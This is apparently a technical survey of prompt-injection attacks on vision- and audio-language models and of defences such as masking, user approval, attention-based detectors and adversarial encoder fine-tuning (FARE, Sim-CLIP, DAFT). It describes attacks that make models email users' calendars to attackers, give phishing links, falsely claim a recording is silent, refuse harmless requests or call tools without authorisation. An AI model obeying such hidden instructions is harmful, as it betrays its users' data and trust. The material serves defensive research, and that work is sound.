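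They expect masking to disrupt ordinary use very little because it affects only selected regions. But a mistake could be dangerous on a device that people use to read safety notices. Many of these notices are commands, such as signs telling people not to enter, and the scorer has to distinguish them from grammatically similar instructions to the model.

The second defence, Token-Drift Gated Feature Pullback, works inside the encoder. It processes the original photograph and TaCo-Guard's masked version, then compares the two vectors for each image token. Most tokens should have similar vectors in both versions, while those affected by the suspicious text should differ a good deal. The defence moves these vectors part of the way back towards the masked version. If z is a token's vector in the original and c its vector in the masked copy, the model receives

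z′ = (1 − α)z + αc,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far apart z and c are. With α at 0 the token stays as it was, and with α at 1 the masked version replaces it. The aim is to weaken the instruction without losing everything else in that part of the picture.

The researchers tried this only on the exit question, with two open models. On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the attack succeeded in about 35 per cent of attempts without the defence and 8 per cent with it. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was about 4 per cent without the defence and zero with it. If each rate is based on 26 photographs, successes fell from nine to two on Llama and from one to none on Qwen.

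Masking alone produced exactly the same figures as the second defence on both models, so there is no evidence that the second defence blocks more attacks. It may let the model keep more useful detail, but that would need to be measured separately. The second defence also depends on masking for its clean copy. If character recognition misses the malicious text, the text remains in both versions, and their vectors hardly differ, so the defence has nothing to correct. It also requires a second encoder pass for every picture and access to the encoder, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have.

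### Previews, approval and fewer tools

Other protections work whether or not the encoder or the language model recognises an attack. Trail of Bits recommends that products stop shrinking pictures and instead limit the dimensions of uploads. The model then receives the same picture that the user sees, though this is somewhat inconvenient for people with large photographs. If a product must change a picture, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version that the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs.

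A preview of the reduced image would probably have exposed the image-scaling attack, because the instruction becomes legible at that size. It would be less effective against InkJect, which uses white text on a white background. In Ghostcommit, the agent opens the image by itself during a longer task, so a person may never have a chance to look at a preview. A visually impaired person wearing smart glasses also cannot use a preview to check for misleading text.

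Asking the user for approval adds protection at a later stage. Trail of Bits regards secure design of the whole system as the strongest defence, and says that text in an image should never start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit consent. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, an approval request that mentioned sending calendar entries to an unknown address would have given the user a clear reason to refuse. The request has to state what the tool call will do, because a user who expects the assistant to use Zapier may approve a request that only names Zapier.

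Approval is less useful when the harmful action resembles the work the user asked for. A coding agent has to write files, and a developer asked to approve a new file may not notice that a list of numbers in it contains the project's passwords. A request for approval would be more informative when the agent first tries to open the file that stores those passwords, because ordinary programming tasks seldom require it. The Ghostcommit researchers recommend monitoring agents for such unexplained access.

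A product can also withhold tools or data that a task does not need. Malwarebytes advises companies to restrict coding agents' access to secrets. A restriction can also cover only part of a conversation. For example, an assistant could lose its ability to send email while it works with a picture from an unknown source. The restriction would have to stay in place after the assistant has finished with the picture, because a model can repeat an injected instruction in its answer and then follow it in later turns, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2023.

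Such restrictions cannot prevent every harm. In DeepKeep's website test, the agent needed permission to write code, which also allowed it to add the unwanted login system, so someone would have had to review the code to catch it. When smart glasses wrongly describe stairs as a flat path, there is no action to block. The wearer's safety depends on the description being right, or on a separate source of information such as a depth sensor or a cane.

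### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

Researchers staged all of these image attacks. There are records of real attacks on AI agents, but the two most recent records concern text.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but that agents receive in full. Automated filtering and a manual check left 2,281 passages addressed to AI agents. Two thirds of these were projects' notes for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one for every 3.3 million items searched.

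The attacks were rare but often well prepared. More than half targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort reports, review proposals or run automated tests, and about one in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields. In July 2026 someone posted an apparently ordinary error report on the public page for Gemini CLI that contained a hidden instruction for the project's agent to expose an access token. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks outside GitHub on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them. None worked after they removed the hidden comments.

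Software can remove hidden comments reliably because they follow a fixed format, which text in an image does not.

According to Abbi Labs' *Breakdown*, the security group Unit 42 reported on 5 December 2026 that 531 websites had the same page of instructions for coding agents. The instructions, presented as a backup routine, were to copy a project's entire history to an unfamiliar server. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent complied.

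The GitHub search did not examine pictures, so its low count is not evidence that image attacks are equally rare. Searching pictures in a similar way would be harder because software would have to read every one, including those whose text appears only after resizing.

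## Hidden instructions in sound

A voice assistant often receives its user's commands through the same microphone as the material it has to work on, such as a song to name or a meeting to summarise. The encoder processes all these sounds as one waveform, without the labels that tell a model whether text or an image came from the user or from a tool. Developers cannot solve this by telling the model to treat everything it hears as data, because the assistant would then ignore its user's commands.

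### Speech that anyone can hear

An attacker can say the instruction aloud. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which introduces a detector for malicious speech, describes a speaker who asks for the weather forecast and then for the assistant's confidential instructions. Such requests get through because speech recognisers transcribe harmful words as accurately as harmless ones. However, people nearby can hear them too. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) also reports that instructions in a synthetic voice are ineffective where there is a lot of other sound.

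In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues tested five leading models in four scenarios, including interfering sounds and attempts to sway a model's judgement, and found that the models differed greatly in how well they coped with injected audio. An audible instruction is presumably most dangerous when nobody is listening, for example when an agent opens voice messages by itself.

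A computed perturbation is harder to notice. The recording still sounds like the original song or conversation, perhaps with some echo or noise, and contains no spoken instruction. People could easily hear the changes in early attacks of this kind on speech recognisers, and the attacks failed when played through a loudspeaker. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) made progress on both problems, and a human study confirmed that listeners effectively could not hear the changes.

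### AudioHijack

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published AudioHijack, the most extensive study of instructions hidden in sound. The team is from Zhejiang University and two universities in Singapore, and is separate from the Berkeley and Meta group that tuned written text in document images.

The attacker in their study is a third party who can alter a recording but cannot see, hear or change the user's request. This could be someone who posts a song or video online, takes part in a meeting that an assistant is summarising, or sends a voice message to an agent such as OpenClaw. The attacker must also have the model's weights, which greatly limits who can mount the attack.

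The researchers attacked 13 open models with between two and nine billion parameters. Three use discrete audio tokens, nine use continuous features and one uses both. The attacks aimed at six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming that the recording is empty or that the model cannot hear it;
- refusing a harmless request;
- stating a falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat;
- giving the user a phishing link;
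- taking on a different persona, such as a pirate;
- calling a tool without authorisation.

The researchers tested each altered 15-second recording with 100 typed or spoken requests that they had not used to compute the alteration. Three language models judged whether the intended misbehaviour had occurred. A tool call counted only if it ran with the right name and arguments.

The paper gives average success rates of 79 to 96 per cent. The lowest and highest rates both come from tool calls, which the researchers tested on only three models. For the other five misbehaviours, the averages across all 13 models were 84 to 94 per cent. The attacks still worked when the user typed the request, even though the model then did not need to take commands from the recording.

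The attack succeeded against SpeechGPT in 15 to 42 per cent of cases, much less often than against the other models. SpeechGPT has only 1,000 audio tokens, while the other two models that rely on discrete tokens have more than 16,300 each. Chen and colleagues think the small vocabulary gave the attack too few options. A small vocabulary probably also preserves less of the sound, so developers who use one for protection might have to accept poorer understanding of speech.

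The attack makes the model include the attacker's text in its answer, and the model then usually acts on that text as if the user had asked for it. The 2023 work on images and sounds exploited the same weakness. Two of the models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes corrected the falsehood later in the answer.

The three models that could use tools had access to web search, file downloads, a calendar and email. The attacks made them run an unauthorised search in 91 to 100 per cent of attempts and download a malicious file in 78 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and the form of the attacker's text. The most harmful attack made the model read the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. It succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts on Ultravox, 83 per cent on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59 per cent on Voxtral-Mini.

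Chen and colleagues calculated these rates as a product of three shares: attempts in which the model made the calls, calls with valid syntax, and valid calls that ran correctly. For Voxtral-Mini this gives

0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59.

So in most of the failed attempts, the model never completed the calls. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which stopped the attack.

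An attack of this kind has to work whatever the user asks. On Voxtral-Mini, recordings computed for a single request succeeded with other requests in 18 to 65 per cent of attempts, while those computed for many requests succeeded in more than 77 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one. With an unaltered recording, most of the attention went to the user's request. The altered recordings drew attention away from the request, so its wording mattered less.

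Altering a small part of a recording can change how a model responds to the whole of it. On Gemma-3n, the smallest of the models, altering 15 seconds made the model respond that it could not hear the clip. This worked in 97 per cent of attempts with a one-minute clip and 58 per cent with a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89 per cent. However, the researchers knew the whole clip when they computed the change, and someone speaking in a live meeting cannot know what the other participants will say.

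### Whether people notice the changes

Chen and colleagues disguised their changes as reverberation, the echo of a room, an approach that some of the same researchers had developed for older audio systems in *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023). They call the changes highly imperceptible based on software that compares sound signals, but they did not ask anyone to listen to the recordings.

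One of the measures, PESQ, estimates how people would rate speech quality on a scale up to about 4.5. The altered speech scored 3.16, compared with 2.23 and 1.18 for two older methods that add noise. Another measure compares the power of the recording with that of the change. On average, the change had between about a 1,000th and a 700th of the recording's power, and music concealed it best by this measure.

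For the reverberation method, the researchers compared the altered recording with a version of the original to which they had added natural echo. These figures show how closely the result resembles an ordinary recording with echo, but are a poor measure of how different it sounds from the original. That difference may not matter to an attacker who posts an unfamiliar song, because listeners have no original to compare it with. A familiar voice that suddenly seems to come from a larger room could attract attention.

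Signal measures also may not reflect what people hear. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) cite research by Vadillo and Santana in which simple signal measures agreed poorly with human judgement.

*Hearing Without Noticing?* provides some direct evidence from a different attack, which uses altered music to mislead commercial speech recognisers and voice assistants. In a study with 200 participants, 55.6 per cent took the altered recordings for ordinary audio when the researchers played them in a physical setting. The paper presents this as a clear improvement on earlier methods, but more than four in ten participants did not take the recordings for ordinary audio.

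Press reports overstated the evidence from AudioHijack. Futurism's *The Quiet Place* calls the altered audio "completely undetectable to the human ear", and the headline of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* could suggest ultrasound. AudioHijack changes an audible recording, which is a different kind of attack from ultrasonic commands that microphones pick up but people cannot hear.

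### Voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI

The researchers also attacked three commercial voice agents, one on Microsoft's Azure service and two from Mistral AI. For each misbehaviour, they used 50 attacks that had already succeeded on an open model running on their own computers. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that also succeeded on each commercial agent, so the figures are not success rates for new attacks.

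| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses the request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States a falsehood | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Gives a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Changes persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

For the first two agents, the attacker had the weights of an open version of the same model. For Voxtral Small, the researchers used recordings computed on Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a much smaller language model. Most attacks still worked fairly often, but the phishing link rarely appeared. As with images, attacks that required exact text transferred less well than those that required only a general effect.

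All these attacks therefore needed the weights of the target model or of a close relative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks do not yet transfer well enough between models, especially those from different families. They did not report attacks on the voice modes of ChatGPT or Gemini, whose weights are secret. According to Futurism, lead author Meng Chen told IEEE Spectrum that computing the altered signal takes only half an hour.

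The word "agent" may also suggest more than the researchers tested, since they sent the recordings through the providers' programming interfaces and defined the tools themselves. They left phones, smart speakers and complete assistant products to future work. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues studied physical settings in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They made the open model Qwen2-Audio respond to a wake phrase or to a command to change a calendar entry. They also found that playing computed background noise while a person was talking to the model made its answers considerably worse.

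Chen and colleagues informed Microsoft and Mistral AI before publication, supplied examples of the attack, and later released their code and data. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft said the research improves understanding of how resilient models are and developers can add safeguards in their applications. Mistral AI did not respond before the article appeared.

### One perturbation for many recordings

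In December 2025, Ziv and colleagues showed that an attacker may need access only to a model's audio encoder. They attacked Qwen2-Audio-7B, whose encoder comes from Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser.

For each of three phrases, the researchers computed a single noise pattern they could add to any recording. The pattern makes the encoder's vectors resemble those for the spoken phrase, whatever the original speaker says. They tested each pattern on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections, none of which they had used to compute it. The table shows the success rates as percentages.

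| Phrase | Average | Speech read aloud | Telephone-style speech, three accents | Single words, one second long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlock the door" | 92.6 | 94.5 | 97.7 | 85.5 |
| "I will delete your data" | 91.5 | 89.0 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| "Hey Qwen" | 72.8 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 61.0 |

Random noise of the same maximum size never succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's transcription matched the phrase, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", the researchers also accepted common misspellings of the name.

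None of the attacks on image encoders alone produced exact wording like this, probably because Whisper's vectors represent something different. Whisper was trained to turn speech into text, so its vectors encode a sequence of words, and a model that transcribes a recording only has to write those words down.

The same criterion limits what the result proves, because the researchers measured what the model transcribed and did not test whether an assistant connected to a lock would open it. A transcribed "Unlock the door" would be serious in an assistant that treats every sentence it hears as a command, but much less so if the user has asked it to summarise a lecture. AudioHijack's tool tests are better evidence of harmful actions, but they required access to the whole model.

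Computing the perturbation on the encoder alone used half the memory of computing it through the whole model and was 3.7 times as fast. Ziv and colleagues did not compare the success rates of the two approaches. They also tested only one model, so their argument that other systems with the same encoder are at risk is plausible but unproven.

They limited the change to 0.02 at any instant, on a scale where the loudest possible signal is usually 1. They describe the change as perceptually subtle, but did not test this with listeners either. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, noise with a similar limit, though perhaps of a different size, gave the poorest speech quality of the three methods. People might well hear the pattern as a hiss in quiet speech.

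### Defences tried against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues found no existing defence designed for injections hidden in sound, so they adapted several from other fields. The first was a warning in the prompt, with examples of a normal and an injected exchange. On Voxtral-Mini, it lowered the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points for most misbehaviours, and by more for refusals and phishing links. The recordings had been computed for the undefended model, so they were not designed to get past the warning.

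In another defence, the model checked whether its answer matched the user's request. This check raised false alarms on 4 per cent of ordinary answers but caught only 28 per cent of attacks. It hardly ever caught false refusals or claims that the recording was empty, because such answers still look like replies to the user.

The researchers then tried to detect altered recordings from changes in the model's output. Perturbations are often fragile, so hiding part of a recording should affect an altered one differently from a clean one. If p is the model's set of probabilities for what it will write, and q is the same set after some audio tokens have been masked, the detector calculates

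D = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p),

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The usual score for such a detector is the chance that it rates an altered recording as more suspicious than a clean one, with 0.5 for guessing. This detector scored 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how many tokens it masked. When set to make both kinds of error equally often, it misjudged 21 to 36 per cent of clean recordings and the same share of altered ones.

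WaveGuard, a defence for speech recognisers, compares the recogniser's output before and after slightly distorting the sound, such as by filtering or resampling it. Chen and colleagues' adaptation scored below 0.6, little better than guessing. They suspect that such distortions fail to remove changes that resemble echo. Their scores measure only detection, so they do not show how often the attack would still work if a service filtered every recording before passing it to the model.

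The best detector looked at attention, which the attack has to redirect in order to work with unknown requests. It computes

D = W_recording − W_request,

where the two terms are lists of the attention weights that the model's answer gives to the recording and to the user's request, taken across all layers. A simple classifier then separates normal from suspicious patterns. It found 93 per cent of the altered recordings, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct.

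The second figure would be much lower in ordinary use. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, the detector raised a false alarm on about 2 per cent of the clean ones. At that rate, in a service where one recording in a thousand is an attack, about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and redirects the attention less strongly. The detector then found 69 per cent of attacks, down from 93 per cent, and 90 per cent of its alarms were correct, down from 98 per cent. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points, so the detector makes the attack somewhat harder but does not prevent it.

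### Defences designed for jailbreaks

Most other published defences for audio-language models address jailbreaks. The review *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) divides these defences into separate models that filter the input, methods that intervene without retraining, and additional safety training. It notes that filters cause delays and remain vulnerable to sophisticated perturbations.

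ALMGuard (Jin et al., 2025) works on the sound before it reaches the language model. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that Jin et al. found models' safety judgements depend on different frequency bands from those needed to understand speech. ALMGuard masks or monitors the safety-related bands to disrupt a jailbreak while keeping normal speech intelligible. The survey classes it as a jailbreak defence and does not mention tests on injected instructions.

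Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) found in *SPIRIT* that adding imperceptible noise to speech could produce jailbreaks that succeeded in up to 100 per cent of attempts. Repairing the model's hidden states while it runs raised robustness to these jailbreaks to as much as 99 per cent, with negligible loss of utility and no retraining.

*AEGIS* (2026) builds on the observation that a model's middle layers can register that a request is risky even when the model goes on to answer it. The defence reads this signal and, if the risk is high, switches on small extra networks in the later layers that strengthen the refusal. The researchers tested it on six models and three collections of jailbreaks, and found that it also worked on kinds of jailbreak left out of its training. Defences that rely on the prompt are less developed. *JALMBench* (2025) took warnings written for vision-language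 models, replaced words such as "image" with "audio", and tested them, also on jailbreaks.

Defences that work against jailbreaks may not work against injected instructions. A defence that looks for harmful requests has little to detect when the attacker wants the model to email a calendar, since a user might make the same request. Strengthening refusals does not help against an attack that aims to make the model refuse. Repairing hidden states or filtering the signal could still work if the method removes the perturbation regardless of its purpose, but this needs testing. The defence ARGUS addresses injected instructions in sound, images and video.

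VoiceSHIELD-Small lists spoken prompt injection among the threats that motivate it. This type of detector is better suited to audible commands than to hidden perturbations. A perturbation computed for one model may not affect a different speech recogniser, in which case the transcript would contain only the harmless conversation.

Asking the user for confirmation stopped some of the attacks on Voxtral-Mini. In a voice assistant, however, the user may give approval through the same microphone that picks up the attack, so a recording that is still playing could supply the answer. Approval on a screen would be safer.

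## Retraining the image encoder to resist small changes

A computed perturbation hardly changes a picture but changes the encoder's vectors a lot. If the vectors changed less, the language model would receive nearly the same input as before the attack. Developers try to achieve this with adversarial fine-tuning, in which they repeatedly attack a trained encoder and adjust its weights so that the attacks have less effect. The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Schlarmann and colleagues adapted it to vision-language models in 2024 with FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), and later methods build on FARE or are compared with it.

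### How FARE trains an encoder

For each training picture, FARE searches for the altered copy, within a fixed budget, whose vector lies furthest from the original encoder's vector for the unaltered picture. It then adjusts the new encoder to shrink that distance. The loss for one picture x is

L(φ, x) = the maximum of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

and the finished encoder is

φ* = the φ that minimises L(φ, x₁) + L(φ, x₂) + … + L(φ, xₙ).

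Here φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and φ is the copy in training. The training pictures are x₁ to xₙ, and z is the altered version of a picture x. ‖z − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and the budget ε limits that change. φ(z) and φ₀(x) are vectors, and the double bars with the small 2 give their squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Researchers call this a min-max objective because the defender minimises the largest distance the attacker can find.

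Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so FARE approximates it with ten gradient steps per image. A longer search may find a more damaging change, so a low training loss does not prove that the encoder is safe.

FARE needs no labels because it uses the original encoder's vector as the target. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to match each attacked picture with its class name in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This distorted the vectors for subjects outside those classes.

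The new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the projector or language model. The unaltered picture is one of the permitted choices of z in the formula, so if the largest distance is small, the distance for the unaltered picture is small too. The projector then receives roughly the vectors it was trained to convert. On 500 ImageNet pictures without an attack, the FARE encoder's vectors were an average squared distance of 48 from the original encoder's, compared with 293 for TeCoA. Under attacks within 4/255, the FARE encoder's vectors were 82 from the original encoder's vectors for the unaltered pictures, while the original encoder's own vectors moved by 904.

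Schlarmann and colleagues applied the formula only to the class token, a single vector that summarises the whole picture, whereas LLaVA's language model receives the vectors of all the patches. Including the patches took more memory and brought no improvement in their early experiments. They trained the encoder for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

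### Results from 2024

Schlarmann and colleagues trained one encoder with a budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255, then put each into LLaVA-1.5. The table compares both encoders with the original CLIP, using caption scores for the first task and the percentage of correct answers for the others.

| Task | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 2/255 | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO), clean | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 |
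| Captions (COCO), attacked at 4/255 | 3.1 | 31.0 | 40.9 |
| General questions (VQAv2), clean | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| General questions (VQAv2), attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 30.5 |
| Questions about text (TextVQA), clean | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| Questions about text (TextVQA), attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 10.9 |

The retrained encoders kept the model from failing completely, but even the stronger one lost 60 per cent of its caption score under attack.

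FARE did much better against attackers who wanted the model to produce an exact text. The researchers chose six target texts, including a phishing link and a command to send an email, and tried each on 25 pictures. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP at either budget, and none succeeded against the encoder trained at 4/255. The researchers conclude in the abstract that hidden attacks on users "are no longer possible". This is too strong, because no successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 per cent, and they tested no changes larger than 4/255.

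These results are dated. LLaVA-1.5 is from 2023, and later studies have tested the same kind of encoder against larger changes and compared it with stronger alternatives.

### What Sim-CLIP changed

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If a is the vector for the altered picture and c the vector for the clean one, training minimises

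−(a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖).

Both vectors come from the encoder being trained, so it could get a perfect score by giving every picture the same vector. To prevent this, Sim-CLIP holds one vector constant while it adjusts the other, then swaps their roles and averages the two losses.

Hossain and Imteaj argue that distances become uninformative in spaces with many dimensions because all points are about equally far apart. However, as Schlarmann and colleagues point out, the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals 2 − 2 cos(a, c), so squared distance and cosine similarity differ only in how they treat length. Schlarmann and colleagues chose squared distance because models such as LLaVA use the vectors without rescaling them to length 1. Sim-CLIP's formula also does not compare the new vectors with those of the original encoder. The new vectors presumably stay close to the old ones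 because the training is short.

In Sim-CLIP's own tests on COCO captions at 4/255, Sim-CLIP scored 90.3 and FARE scored 83.5. But FARE had scored only 40.9 in its developers' tests on the same task at the same perturbation budget, so the Sim-CLIP tests probably used a weaker attack. The choice of attack can affect scores more than the choice of defence. When Schlarmann and colleagues used an older method to attack another model, OpenFlamingo, with a FARE encoder, it still scored 55.6 on captions. Their own series of attacks cut the score to 21.7 at the same budget and in about an eighth of the time.

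In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tested both encoders against the same strong attack. At 4/255, Sim-CLIP's large lead on COCO captions disappeared, with a score of 34.6 against FARE's 35.1. Sim-CLIP did slightly better on three sets of questions, averaging 25 per cent correct against FARE's 22.

### Adding captions

FARE uses no text at all, although attacks on a whole model often work by breaking the match between a picture and its description. In July 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, kept FARE's loss and added a second one based on captions. They call the method DAFT. With a for the altered picture's vector, r for CLIP's text vector of the right caption and w for that of a wrong caption, the loss is

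max(cos(a, w) − cos(a, r) + m, 0) + γ‖a − φ₀(x)‖².

The first part is zero once the picture is closer to the right caption than to the wrong one by at least the margin m = 0.2. The second part is FARE's distance, weighted by γ = 0.5. The search for the altered picture maximises the same sum.

For each picture, the wrong caption is the one in the current batch most similar to the altered picture. When the researchers used the least similar caption instead, the encoder was almost as vulnerable as the original CLIP, because telling the two captions apart was too easy to teach it anything.

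Wang and colleagues retrained FARE on the same COCO pictures with the same budget of 4/255, so their comparison is fairer than most. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5, and the question columns show the average percentage correct over four collections.

| Largest change | Captions, CLIP | Captions, FARE | Captions, DAFT | Questions, CLIP | Questions, FARE | Questions, DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
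| None | 121.6 | 107.8 | 105.3 | 55.3 | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| 2/255 | 7.9 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 2.5 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| 4/255 | 4.1 | 45.2 | 48.1 | 0.4 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| 8/255 | 2.1 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 16.6 |

DAFT gained two or three caption points under attack and lost about as many on clean pictures. It gained around one percentage point on questions, and with 1,000 test items per collection, chance could explain part of that. Most of the protection comes from FARE's part of the loss. At 2/255, FARE's part alone gave an average caption score of 39.2 over two collections, the caption part alone gave 30.1, and the two together gave 41.5.

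Other recent work varies this approach. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains several robust encoders together and keeps their vectors aligned. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on attacked web images and their accompanying text, and reports results at 1/255.

### Attacks larger than the trained budget

The 2024 encoders were trained to resist changes of up to two or four brightness steps (2/255 or 4/255) in each colour value. Later studies of injected content allow much larger changes. Liu and Lao used 16/255 in *VisInject*, and the images that slanted a model's answers used 32/255. These limits let an attacker move every colour value four or eight times as far as the larger training limit.

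Some serious attacks fall within the trained range. Bailey and colleagues made an undefended LLaVA output a fixed sentence in 94 per cent of cases with pixel changes of at most 4/255. An encoder that stops such attacks forces attackers to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice. The greater visibility does not help a user whose agent opens images unattended.

Resistance fades gradually beyond the trained budget. In the table above, FARE's caption score falls from 45.2 at 4/255 to 28.3 at 8/255. Attacks meant to produce an exact text also start to work again. Malik and colleagues found in 2025 that none of 75 attempts succeeded against FARE or Sim-CLIP at 4/255, while at 8/255 nine succeeded against FARE and two against Sim-CLIP.

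A later study, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), reports worse results for FARE, with only partial resistance at 4/255 and largely successful targeted attacks at 8/255. The researchers had retrained FARE for larger pictures, which may explain the difference, and both studies used only 25 pictures and three target texts. The 2026 results again depended heavily on the attack. At 8/255, FARE kept an average caption score of 39.0 against a single attack but only 13.0 against a combination of attacks.

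With image changes of 16/255 or more, these studies tested jailbreaks but not whether an attacker could make the model output a chosen text. Schlarmann and colleagues computed jailbreak images separately for each encoder and tried them with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests produced harmful answers.

| Largest change | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 |
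| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

By this test, FARE worked well even when the image changes were four and eight times the maximum size used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues call the result preliminary and warn that it may overestimate the encoder's resistance, since jailbreak methods were still improving.

Later jailbreak tests give conflicting results on how well FARE works. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) found that FARE gave no protection at 16/255 on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2. The average rate of toxic answers was 21.0 per cent, compared with 20.8 for the original CLIP and 14.1 for Sim-CLIP. At 128/255, FARE halved the rate from 30.4 to 15.2 per cent. A defence should not work better against a stronger attack, so these figures, which come from only 100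 requests, are probably noisy. *Robust-LLaVA* also tested at 128/255, but with 1,200 requests. FARE did clearly better than Sim-CLIP in that test, reducing the number of toxic answers from 503 to 299, while Sim-CLIP reduced it only to 422.

Even if results against jailbreaks were good, only a direct test could show how often prompt injection works at the larger budget. An injection often needs an exact text, and the larger budget gives an attacker more room to produce it.

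### The price on ordinary pictures

Training with a larger budget may help, but it reduces accuracy on clean images. Doubling FARE's budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered the clean caption score from 109.9 to 102.4. Faint edges, textures and small print may differ from their surroundings by only a few brightness steps, so an encoder that does not respond to changes of that size loses some of this detail.

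Retraining lowers accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA's score on science questions fell only from 64.5 to 62.3 per cent, but its score on questions about text fell by a quarter. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoder by itself to classify satellite pictures, accuracy dropped from 62.6 to 18.3 per cent. Bad viewing conditions also do more harm after retraining. In *Robust-LLaVA*, going from the lightest to the heaviest simulated fog lowered the caption score by 14 per cent with the original CLIP and by 84 per cent with FARE. An encoder that resists an attacker's changes may therefore be less reliable for outdoor cameras in bad weather.

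One option is to accept less protection and use the encoder trained at 2/255, which stayed closer to CLIP on every task. Malik and colleagues (2026) propose a more thorough solution. They argue that FARE and Sim-CLIP cannot become much more robust as long as their vectors must stay close to CLIP's. They therefore took encoders that other researchers had trained against attacks from the start on web-scale collections of images and text, and trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them.

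The best encoder of the same size as CLIP captioned both clean and attacked pictures better than FARE. Its average caption score on clean pictures was 96.1, compared with 87.6 for FARE and 100.3 for CLIP. Under the combined attack at 8/255, it scored 41.6, compared with 13.0 for FARE and 1.1 for CLIP. It also read text in clean pictures more accurately than FARE, with 39 per cent correct compared with 31 per cent. Also training the projector and language model on attacked pictures raised accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent. The same training failed with ordinary CLIP, whose scores under the combined attack stayed at zero.

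This solution lacks FARE's main convenience, because the developer has to retrain the vision-language model. Except for jailbreaks, the tests also used perturbations no larger than 8/255, so they narrow but do not close the gap between the perturbation sizes defended against and those used in attacks.

### Models with other encoders

FARE is convenient only for vision-language models that use CLIP exactly as published. Developers of many newer models train CLIP further together with the language model, or start from a different encoder. The projectors in these models are trained on different vectors, so a robust copy of CLIP would not fit. Schlarmann and colleagues reply that a developer can apply FARE after the model is finished, using the model's own encoder as φ₀. The formula allows this, but they did not test it. DAFT would be harder to adapt because its caption loss needs a text encoder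 whose vectors match the image encoder's.

In a model with several image encoders, each one needs protection. *Robust-LLaVA* combined a robust encoder with the original CLIP encoder. Under attack at 4/255, the combination's caption score was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone, so the attacker could evidently mislead the model through the CLIP encoder.

Only someone with the weights can retrain an encoder, so customers of closed models cannot do it. Publishing a robust encoder can also help attackers. Mei and colleagues found that attack images computed on the robust encoder FARE did more harm to models with other encoders than those computed on ordinary CLIP.

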